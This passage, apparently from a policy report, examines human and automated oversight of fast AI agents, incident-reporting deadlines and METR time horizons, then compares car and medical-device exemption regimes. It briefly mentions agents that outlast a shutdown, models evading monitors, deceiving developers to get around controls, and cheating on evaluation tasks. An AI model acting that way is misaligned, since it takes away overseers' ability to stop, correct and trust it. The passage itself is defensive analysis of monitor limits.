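Even a fully staffed review doesn't protect anyone if the reviewers don't read what they approve. The clearest evidence comes from a study of older software, *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), which examined the screens that listed what a phone app could access before a user installed it. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions, and only 3 percent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent,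 Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. That figure is harder to interpret, because most of the requests may have been harmless, and a careful reader would have approved those too. But somebody who has approved a long run of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely. If they don't read it, the failure is silent in the sense used earlier, because the record looks the same either way.

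A stop button has a similar weakness. If an overseer takes two minutes to notice a problem and press it, the 1,000 agents will have taken another 24,000 actions. Pressing it may not stop everything either, since, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*, an agent may already have delegated work, scheduled a later task or started a program that runs without it. A shutdown has to find and cancel all of these, and it may not be able to undo changes to other people's systems. Aircraft certification allows for the time a pilot needs to react, and share trading has automatic limits for events too fast for a person to stop. Article 14 specifies no reaction time, so a provider has to work out how much harm its system could do before a person could halt it.

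### Deadlines for reporting harm

The Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set very different deadlines for the initial report of a serious incident.

| Rule | Incident | Initial report due |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
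| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Death of a person | 10 days |
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

California also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This is the only deadline here that depends on harm that hasn't happened yet. The Code sets its deadlines by the type of harm, so the deadline for reporting a cyberattack is five days whether the attack lasts ten minutes or a month.

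The Code's reporting period begins when the signatory knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so no deadline is missed if nobody notices an incident for three weeks. Even with prompt detection, the 1,000 agents in the example could take 86.4 million actions in the five days the Code allows for reporting a breach.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, and what the signatory has done or recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later. The signatory must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports help a regulator find out who was responsible and help other developers avoid a repeat, even if the incident was over in a minute.

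This works only if the records survive, and the Code prepares well for that problem in fast systems. Recital (j), in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, warns that the information leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of it, and so calls for companies to keep track of such information before anything goes wrong. For a system that takes 720,000 actions an hour, good logs probably matter more than whether the deadline is two days or five.

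The deadlines usually won't limit the damage, because a report can be complete and on time but still too late to stop anything. Long incidents are an exception. The main events of the Hugging Face break-in lasted about a week, so a company that noticed on the first day and reported within five days would have informed its regulator before they ended. Reports can also come before any harm, since California's definition includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt.

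Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code lists "high velocity" among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk, and explains that a risk can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations". Appendix 1.3.3 names several sources of risk that affect pace, including computing power that lets a model work faster, running many copies in parallel, and the level of human oversight. Signatories must consider these when they identify risks, and decide before release whether the risks are acceptable. The Code therefore relies mainly on prevention to deal with fast harm. But it leaves each signatory to estimate how fast is too fast, and Measure 9.3 does not shorten the deadline for a signatory that has identified a high-velocity risk.

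### Human effort as a yardstick

A human-uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people do something dangerous, usually by testing them on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, then compare the groups. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the system and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the system has tripled the success rate. This method suits a danger the Code describes as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

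The design assumes that a person does the task and the AI only helps. If an agent could do the whole task alone, the participants' skill would be irrelevant, and the result might depend mostly on whether they let it work. The comparison group also has to work without similar tools. As more people use AI every day, this condition becomes harder to arrange and less like ordinary life.

The Code also uses human labour to define the outside attackers that security measures should withstand. They are "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals" who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Three months of work by ten people comes to about 4,800 hours. If a thousand agents each worked as fast as one of these professionals, and the work divided evenly, they would finish in about five hours. Real attacks don't divide so evenly. The wording "roughly comparable"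 also lets a signatory treat a smaller group with good agents as equal to ten professionals, but a signatory that counted only the people would underestimate the threat.

The best-known measurement in human time is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. METR obtains it as follows:

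1. Assemble tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check.
2. Pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as fast as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. Run the agent six times on each task, and check for runs in which it cheated.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and find where it crosses 50 percent.

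The curve has this form, where t is the human time, h the time horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

An agent with a hypothetical horizon of 8 hours and β = 1 would have a 50 percent chance of completing an 8-hour task, 80 percent for a 2-hour task and 20 percent for a 32-hour task. Ten independent attempts at the 32-hour task would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success, which matters if an attacker needs only one. However, real attempts appear to be far from independent in METR's data. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, the only group where repeated attempts would help.

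In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task might take an agent an afternoon. The measure also leaves out quantity. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. This makes sense for measuring ability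 but can mislead someone measuring risk. Trying a simple trick on a million email accounts is a short task by this standard. The labour it required used to limit how many people did it, and agents remove that limit without any increase in their time horizon.

### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

A test can measure a horizon only if it includes tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. In January, METR (2026) described an expanded set of 228 tasks, 31 of which took 8 hours or longer. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours with that set were unreliable.

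Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and METR had more often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. Timing three attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 100 hours would require 9,000 hours of expert work, or about four and a half years of one person's time. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass 100 hours in about seven months.

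The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed them and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. However, METR's contractors take longer than people who do such work daily because they know less about each task, which biases the horizons upward.

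A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A safety framework that required new safeguards after every tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete would require some too early and others too late.

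METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. The November update added tasks that need judgment, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. At 80 percent reliability, time horizons projected from models' scores on a separate capability index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

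Naam compares against projections rather than METR's measured results, but the gap is too large to ignore. How reassuring the gap is depends on the danger. Research is slow partly because nobody can quickly tell whether an idea was good. An agent trying to break into a computer soon finds out whether it succeeded, so hacking is more like METR's tasks than a researcher's working week. As with tests of unwritten reasoning, the test tasks should resemble the risk being assessed. A safety framework should also report how long the agent took and how many copies could run at once, because the time a human would need measures neither.

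### Automated oversight

The main proposal for overseeing agents that act at machine speed is to have other machines check them. Lu points out that a simple network rule can block every connection to the public internet without any analysis of what the agent is trying to do. Such rules work at any speed, but only against dangers that somebody can define in advance. For other dangers, developers use AI monitors that read an agent's actions or reasoning and either block what looks dangerous or pass it to a person.

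A monitor that took one second per action would again allow review before actions take effect, and would slow the agents only modestly. The 1,000 agents would act every 6 seconds, or 600,000 times an hour in total. Suppose that 10 of those actions are harmful, and that the monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 0.5 percent of harmless ones. It would catch 9 of the 10 and raise about 3,000 false alarms. If a person spent 30 seconds on each flagged action, 25 reviewers could handle them, compared with the 6,000 needed to check every action with the agents at full speed. But only about one flag in 330 would be for a harmful action, so the reviewers would be as tempted to click through as the user of a coding agent.

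This arrangement no longer assumes that people can keep up, but it does assume that the monitor is reliable. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments missed only one cheat, but it was looking for a known trick on one kind of task. AISI's simulation suggests that models are getting better at evading monitors. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots, so adding more copies of it might help little. In late 2025, METR was still developing methods for measuring how well automated monitors work, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR hoped to find scaling laws for monitors, meaning regular relationships between a monitor's effectiveness and factors such as its size.

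A developer can measure part of this reliability by planting harmful-looking actions in the stream and counting how many the monitor misses. If the monitor catches all of n planted actions, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of actions of that kind. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 planted actions without a miss, and would have to repeat the test whenever the monitor or the agents changed. The result would cover only the kinds of harm that someone had thought to plant.

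## Exemptions for vehicles without a driver's controls

Most AI rules are too new to show how well they work for designs that break their assumptions. American car standards have a longer record, because manufacturers began asking in 2018 for permission to deploy vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) granted some of these requests and left others undecided until the companies gave up.

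In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a new vehicle meets every federal safety standard that applies to it, and no official approves the model before it goes on sale. NHTSA can later test the vehicle, open an investigation or order a recall. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may make a vehicle for sale, or sell it, unless it complies with those standards.

### How a temporary exemption works

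Section 30113 of the vehicle safety law lets NHTSA exempt a vehicle from particular standards for a limited time. The procedure is in Part 555 of the agency's regulations, so people in the industry call this a Part 555 exemption. The manufacturer has to establish one of four grounds:

- Complying would cause it substantial economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or road-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
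- The exemption would make it easier to develop or road-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety.
- Complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the safety law. Makers of driverless vehicles have relied on the last two grounds, low emissions and equivalent overall safety. The low-emission ground is unrelated to automation, but battery-powered driverless vehicles qualify for it, and its safety test is the looser of the two. For the equivalent-safety ground, the U.S. Code requires "a detailed analysis" of how the vehicle reaches the same overall level of safety.

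An exemption on any ground except hardship covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period and lasts up to two years. A hardship exemption can last up to three years, but only a manufacturer that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year of production can get one. NHTSA invites public comment on each petition and publishes the reasons for its decision. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, every exempt vehicle must carry a permanent label that names the rules it does not meet.

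### Nuro's delivery vehicle

The first automated vehicle to get a Part 555 exemption was Nuro's R2, an electric delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Vehicles with such a low top speed have to meet only one short federal standard, but it required mirrors, a windscreen of approved safety glass, and a reversing camera whose picture disappears soon after the driver shifts out of reverse. Nuro asked to be exempted from all three requirements on 23 October 2018, and the agency granted the request on 11 February 2020, almost 16 months later.

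NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) examines the purpose of each requirement. Mirrors help a human driver see, but the R2's software uses cameras and other sensors. Safety glass protects occupants, and the R2 carries none. The camera image must turn off because it might distract the driver. Leaving the camera on could help the software, and protruding mirrors can be a hazard to other road users, so the exempt vehicle might be slightly safer than a compliant one.

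NHTSA also waived parts of the camera test that nobody could perform on a vehicle of this design. It declined one request because Nuro had misread the rule, which never required what Nuro wanted to avoid. Nuro didn't need an exemption from the seat-belt requirement, because that clause requires a belt at each seat and the vehicle has no seats. Similarly, the Code of Practice's duty to share chains of thought does not apply when there are none.

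The outcome depended on NHTSA's choice of comparison vehicle. The agency compared the R2 with a version of the same vehicle that had the mirrors, the windscreen and the timed camera. Both versions would run the same driving software, so the software could not make one safer than the other, and the agency left the software's driving ability out of its safety finding.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the standards often have "an implicit human operator bias". It wanted Nuro to prove that its software would respond to a likely crash as a driver using mirrors would. NHTSA answered that the law calls for a judgement of relative safety and sets no minimum.

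The agency may well have read the statute correctly, but the objection is right that its comparison leaves out whether anything else on the vehicle does the mirror's old job. The benchmark is a compliant R2, in which nobody looks in the mirror, so the rule already fails to achieve its purpose there even though the vehicle complies. Matching that benchmark therefore shows only that removing the mirror does no harm. NHTSA left open the possibility of considering the software in a petition that covered many more standards.

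Instead it dealt with the software through the terms of the exemption. Nuro had to:

- report any crash within 24 hours, and send detailed data within another seven days, including what the sensors and software did in the 30 seconds before it;
- report every 90 days on miles travelled, software changes, traffic violations and occasions when a remote operator took over;
- meet agency staff every quarter;
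- halt the whole fleet after a cybersecurity incident that might affect safety, and wait for NHTSA's approval to resume;
- keep ownership of the vehicles and be able to order all of them to stop.

Nuro could build up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. The reporting duties would outlast the exemption because they applied for the vehicles' whole useful life.

### General Motors and Ford

General Motors applied before Nuro and never got a decision. In January 2018 it asked to deploy a car with no steering wheel or pedals, based on the Chevrolet Bolt. NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* lists parts of 16 standards that the car would not meet. The agency spent more than a year on the petition before it asked for public comment, and GM withdrew it in 2020.

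GM applied again on 17 February 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi it planned to run through its subsidiary Cruise. The Origin had two rows of seats facing each other, sliding doors and no controls for a driver. NHTSA asked for comments that July but, according to Quartz, had still not acted on the petition when GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024. GM withdrew the petition in October 2024, 32 months after filing it. Ford had withdrawn a petition of its own the previous year, according to Reuters. Ford had filed that petition in July 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's notice of the withdrawal.

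Cruise had problems of its own by then. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck, and dragged her 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. According to Reuters (2025), Cruise later admitted that it had tried to influence federal investigators with a false report, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Carrier Management (2024) reported that GM took a $583 million charge over its decision to pause production in Detroit, where Cruise had already built hundreds of Origins. When GM's chief executive announced the switch back to a Bolt, she cited lower costs and the regulatory uncertainty around the Origin's unusual design.

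### Zoox's robotaxi

Zoox, owned by Amazon, first tried to do without an exemption. In July 2022 it announced that it had self-certified its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA doubted that the vehicle complied and opened an investigation in March 2023. Korosec (2025) reports in *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis* that the agency closed the investigation in August 2025, on the day it announced an exemption for Zoox.

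That exemption came from a separate programme for research and demonstrations, which NHTSA had opened to American-built vehicles that April. Zoox applied on 5 June, while it was still defending its certification, and NHTSA took two months to decide. The exemption covered only the vehicles listed in an appendix to NHTSA's letter, and Zoox could not charge passengers.

On 22 August 2025 Zoox applied under Part 555 for an exemption from parts of eight standards so that it could run a commercial service. The standards cover defrosters, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and two aspects of crash protection. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) gave the public 30 days to comment and drew 120 comments. NHTSA granted a two-year exemption from 31 July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. An interim rule announced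 at the same time allows such exemptions to cover vehicles already built, so Zoox could put its 105 demonstration vehicles into paid service, though it still needed state permits in California.

NHTSA fixed Nuro's terms on the day it granted the exemption, though it kept the power to end the exemption. For Zoox, NHTSA (2026) introduced "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen or tighten as the technology changes. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, lists the main conditions. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, the vehicles may not operate in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must also disclose major software releases, report every month on events such as lane departures, and be able to stop the entire fleet if danger is imminent.

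These changes address an architectural assumption in Part 555. The regulation was written with conventional vehicles in mind, which change little after they leave the factory. A robotaxi's driving ability can change with every software update, so a regulator can infer little about the vehicle a year later from a single decision at the start.

Zoox's petition covered eight standards and a vehicle that carries passengers, but NHTSA could not demand proof that the software drives well. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from a driving system when deciding on an exemption, and that no performance requirements exist for such systems. Cathy Chase, who heads a road-safety group, told Axios that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe".

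### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. As of August 2026, Tesla had not applied for an exemption, and Axios thought it was unlikely to, but InsideEVs wrote that Tesla would need approval similar to Zoox's. The two accounts may describe different points in time. As long as the brake standard requires a foot control, a car without one does not comply. Once NHTSA removes that requirement and others like it, Tesla can certify the Cybercab itself. Tesla could also certify the car before then and risk an investigation like the one Zoox faced. Waiting for the rules to change would also avoid the limit of 2,500 cars a year that comes with an exemption.

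The table gives the time from petition to outcome. Where only the year of a withdrawal is certain, it shows a range.

| Vehicle | Petition | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Bolt without controls | January 2018 | Withdrawn in 2020 | 24 to 35 |
| Nuro R2 | October 2018 | Granted in February 2020 | 16 |
| Ford automated vehicle | July 2021 | Withdrawn in 2023 | 18 to 29 |
| GM and Cruise Origin | February 2022 | Withdrawn in October 2024 | 32 |
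| Zoox, demonstration only | June 2025 | Granted in August 2025 | 2 |
| Zoox, commercial service | August 2025 | Granted in July 2026 | 11 |
| Tesla Cybercab | None by August 2026 | None | None |

### From exemptions to new standards

Amending a standard removes an assumption for every manufacturer, not just the one granted an exemption. NHTSA made the first large amendment in March 2022. Its crash-protection standards had used the driver's seat and the steering wheel as reference points, so it was unclear how they applied to a vehicle with neither. The amendment clarified the requirements for vehicles without manual controls and stopped applying the crash-protection standards to vehicles that never carry people, according to the National Center for Mobility Management's *Cruise relaunches self-driving vehicle fleet in Houston amid federal investigation* (2024).

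GM's petition for the Origin, filed the month before the rule came out, asked for exemptions from nine standards. The Federal Register (2022) notice published that July covers only six, and the new rule probably explains at least part of the difference.

Nuro's exemption did not lead to a lasting change of this kind. In July 2026, more than six years after the R2 decision, NHTSA was reviewing an application from another company, Robomart, to exempt a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board from parts of the same standard.

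NHTSA is now moving faster to change its standards. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, from 30 July 2026, lists the standards the agency has proposed or intends to amend. NHTSA had proposed changes to three of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption, those on defrosters, wipers and brakes, and planned changes to all the others except the one on glazing. The agency expects that after these amendments "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary".

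If so, the conditions attached to exemptions will end too. NHTSA can demand monthly reports from Zoox because Zoox needs its permission, but a company whose car meets the standards doesn't need it. The agency would keep its general powers to order crash reports, investigate defects and require recalls. In January 2025 it also proposed a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, but it has since withdrawn the proposal.

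A performance standard for automated driving would fill the gap. NHTSA is funding a $5 million project with an industry standards group to help write the first one, but the project is due to take three years and Zoox's exemption expires in two. For a time, American rules may therefore no longer require equipment for a driver but not yet set any requirements for the system that replaces the driver.

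Congress could close that gap sooner. A House committee's draft bill of May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles such as lorries. The manufacturer would have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver, which is close to what the Center for Auto Safety wanted from Nuro. But Baker Donelson says the efforts in Congress appear to have stalled. In 2017 the House voted to raise the cap on exemptions in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed the bill.

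### Europe's provisional approvals

In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 covers new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. The manufacturer explains the conflict and submits test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe and clean as the rules require. The authority may then grant a provisional approval. It is valid only in that country, and in any other member state that accepts it, until the European Commission decides whether to authorise approval across the EU. The Commission can limit the number of vehicles, but the full approval must last at least 36 months. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

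The larger difference from Part 555 is that Article 40 obliges the Commission, when it authorises an exemption, to start amending the rule that the technology did not fit. If that rule is a United Nations vehicle regulation, which the EU cannot change alone, the Commission must propose an amendment at the UN. Restrictions on the exempt vehicles end once the amendment is made. An amendment can still take years, but a second manufacturer is less likely to be asking for the same exemption six years later, as Robomart is.

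A regulation written for automated driving can also require a driver. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires the system to hand control back to a person when necessary, so a vehicle with no driver's seat cannot comply. The broader UN regulation on automated driving systems drafted since then relies instead on a safety case and audits of the manufacturer's safety management.

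### What delay cost and whether exempt vehicles were safe

GM lost the most from delay, though nobody can say how much of its loss was due to the regulator. Twenty months passed between the Origin petition and the San Francisco crash. If NHTSA had decided in 11 months, as it later did for Zoox, Cruise might have had Origins in service by early 2023. It might also have recovered some of its investment, or had a larger driverless fleet on the road when its safety management failed. The car that dragged the pedestrian in that crash was a converted Bolt, which had a steering wheel and needed no exemption, so delaying the Origin did not protect her.

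Companies that fit sensors to ordinary cars, as Waymo has done, can avoid the exemption process by leaving in an unused steering wheel. A vehicle designed without driver's controls has to wait for an exemption, even if its layout is safer for passengers. GM's return to the Bolt suggests that this difference affects what companies decide to build.

Nobody has publicly attributed an injury to an exempt vehicle's lack of mirrors, pedals or a windscreen. That supports NHTSA's reasoning about the equipment, but it is weak evidence that the vehicles as a whole are safe. The R2 was slow and carried no one, and by early December 2026 Zoox's commercial exemption had been in force for only four months. The known problems have come from software. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions a recent Zoox recall over how the vehicles drive in heavy smoke, a problem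 that a brake pedal would not have fixed without a driver to use it.

NHTSA's learning from the early exemption conditions shows most clearly in the later ones. Zoox has to report monthly, while Nuro reported every 90 days, and NHTSA can now change the terms without starting over. There is less evidence that reports from exempt vehicles have shaped the standards. One stated purpose of Nuro's reporting was to inform future policy, but in 2026 the agency was again collecting data to help it write a first standard for automated driving.

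### Seven features of an exemption system

Seven features account for most of what went well or badly in these cases, and readers can use them to judge exemption systems in other fields.

1. The burden of proof is on the applicant, which has the engineers and the data. Under Part 555, however, the applicant also bears the cost of silence. No deadline forced NHTSA to answer GM, so a petition could fail without anyone finding fault with the vehicle.

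2. The yardstick of equivalence decides what the applicant has to prove. Comparing a driverless vehicle with the same vehicle plus mirrors tests the mirrors. Comparing it with a vehicle that a person drives would test whether the software can replace the person, which is harder to measure but closer to what the public wants to know.

3. A cap limits the harm from a bad design, and also how fast anyone can learn whether it is bad. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, and each robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet does no worse takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Zoox's 105 demonstration vehicles would need 57 years, but 5,000 vehicles would need about 14 months. The present cap may be too small for a business plan, but it is large enough to produce useful evidence.

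4. An expiry date makes the regulator look again, provided that the terms outlast it. Nuro's vehicles could stay on the road after the exemption ended, so NHTSA was right to attach the reporting duties to the vehicles. Two years is short for a company that has to pay for a production line, and Europe's minimum of three is easier to plan around.

5. A duty to report data matters most when the safety finding is narrow. NHTSA did not assess Nuro's software before the R2 went into service, so crash data and regular reports were its main means of finding out how the software performed. The duty should not disappear just because an amended standard makes the exemption unnecessary.

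6. Public comment improved the terms but did not change the yardstick. State vehicle administrators and safety groups asked for broad reporting from Nuro, while Nuro and the carmakers' trade association wanted much less, and the association wanted it to stop after two years. NHTSA sided with the safety groups. It also added terms on cybersecurity and local authorities after outsiders raised both subjects.

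7. A path to a permanent rule keeps exemptions from becoming a queue. Europe makes the rule change a legal consequence of the exemption, whereas the United States leaves it to the agency's agenda. The permanent rule also has to replace what the old one provided. Deleting the brake pedal requirement is safe because the stopping distances remain, but deleting the mirror requirement is safe only if some other test checks that the vehicle can detect a child behind it.

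## Exemptions and new routes for medical devices

When a low- or moderate-risk medical device fits no existing category, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can create one with its own requirements, which later makers can also use. In American car law, by contrast, an exemption need not lead to a new rule. Most device makers take a quicker route and show that their product is equivalent to one already on sale. Some implants have reached patients this way without a clinical study.

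### Four routes to market

Since 1976, US law has sorted devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in class I, infusion pumps in class II and the riskiest implants in class III. Most class I devices need no review before they go on sale. Makers of other devices usually take one of four routes.

| Route | Devices | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble an earlier one | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device |
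| De Novo classification | New types of low- or moderate-risk device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The same, with much more evidence |
| Humanitarian device exemption | Devices for rare conditions | Reasonable assurance of safety, and a probable benefit |

The name 510(k) comes from a section of the food and drug statute, and regulators call the earlier device the predicate. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains the legal test:

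1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
2. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or differences that do not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".
3. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

In one of the guidance's examples, a maker wants to sell a knee implant with a new coating. The coating is chemically different from the predicate's, but it raises the same questions about whether the body tolerates it and whether the implant stays fixed. The maker can therefore use the 510(k) route and borrow test methods from a hip implant that already has the coating. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010) reported in *Left to Their Own Devices* that only 10 to 15 percent of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data.

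A device with no predicate starts in class III, even if it is harmless, so Congress created De Novo classification in 1997. At first a maker had to apply for 510(k) clearance and fail before using this route, but since 2012 it has been able to apply directly. FDA then puts the new type of device in class I or II. For class II it also writes special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries and monitoring after sale.

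Premarket approval requires the maker to show that its device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. Hines and colleagues found that makers usually submitted a single clinical study, whereas drug companies typically submit two or more. Reviews averaged 283 days in fiscal year 2006, compared with 54 days for 510(k).

The humanitarian exemption covers conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, too few for most large trials. It is the closest of the four to NHTSA's exemptions because it relaxes a requirement for a limited number of uses.

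### How small differences add up

A device that FDA has cleared can be the predicate for another. Hines and colleagues call the result "predicate creep". In 2008, FDA cleared a test that compares a tumour's gene activity with that of 15 common cancers. Its predicate was software that helps diagnose autoimmune disease, whose own predicate was a 1995 screening test for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

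Most chains are less unusual but much longer. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* started with 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found 771 comparisons among 477 devices.

Some invented numbers show why a reviewer may miss the problem. Suppose 3 percent of patients with the original implant need another operation within five years, and each new version raises that rate by a tenth. After n versions, the rate is:

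rₙ = 3% × 1.1ⁿ

The first new version has a rate of 3.3 percent and the tenth has 7.8 percent. A trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. No maker would run such a trial for a small change. Comparing the tenth version with the original would take only about 350 patients in each group, but the 510(k) test does not require that comparison. The same problem could affect AI models that a provider classes as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code of Practice. New versions can also be better than old ones, but a series of clearances would look much the same whether the versions were getting better or worse.

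Makers also have some freedom to choose what they compare their device with. ReGen, a company with an implant for damaged knee cartilage, ran a two-year trial for premarket approval that failed to show a benefit on any of its three main measures. It then applied for 510(k) clearance, arguing that the implant was a surgical mesh like those used to repair hernias. An FDA reviewer pointed out that none of the meshes ReGen compared it with went into a weight-bearing joint. FDA rejected two applications and cleared the third in December 2008. According to Hines and colleagues, FDA later criticised its own handling of the case, including giving in to pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

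### Metal-on-metal hip implants

In a metal-on-metal hip implant, a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. These implants were in class III, but the 1976 law let FDA clear certain class III devices through 510(k) until the agency called for premarket approval applications. FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal cup system, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades.

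The maker, DePuy, had already received clearance for other cups in the range. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), a record for one size of cup, describes the submission as a "line extension" with outer diameters from 64 to 70 millimetres. Even a few extra millimetres may matter. When manufacturers later examined more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips, a larger ball was among the features associated with more wear, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*.

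By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of ASR XL implants needed revision surgery within five years. Ardaugh and colleagues note that this was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The five-year revision rate was about 12 percent for DePuy's related resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it, according to Healio's *DePuy recalls ASR Hip System due to revision rates* (2010). DePuy recalled both implants in August 2010. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one or the other by then.

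The failed implants showed more wear on average than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance had predicted. One factor associated with the wear was load falling mainly on the rim of the cup, so the tests may have been gentler than conditions in some patients' hips. Failed implants are not a fair sample of all implants, but the result led FDA to help develop tests with more extreme loads.

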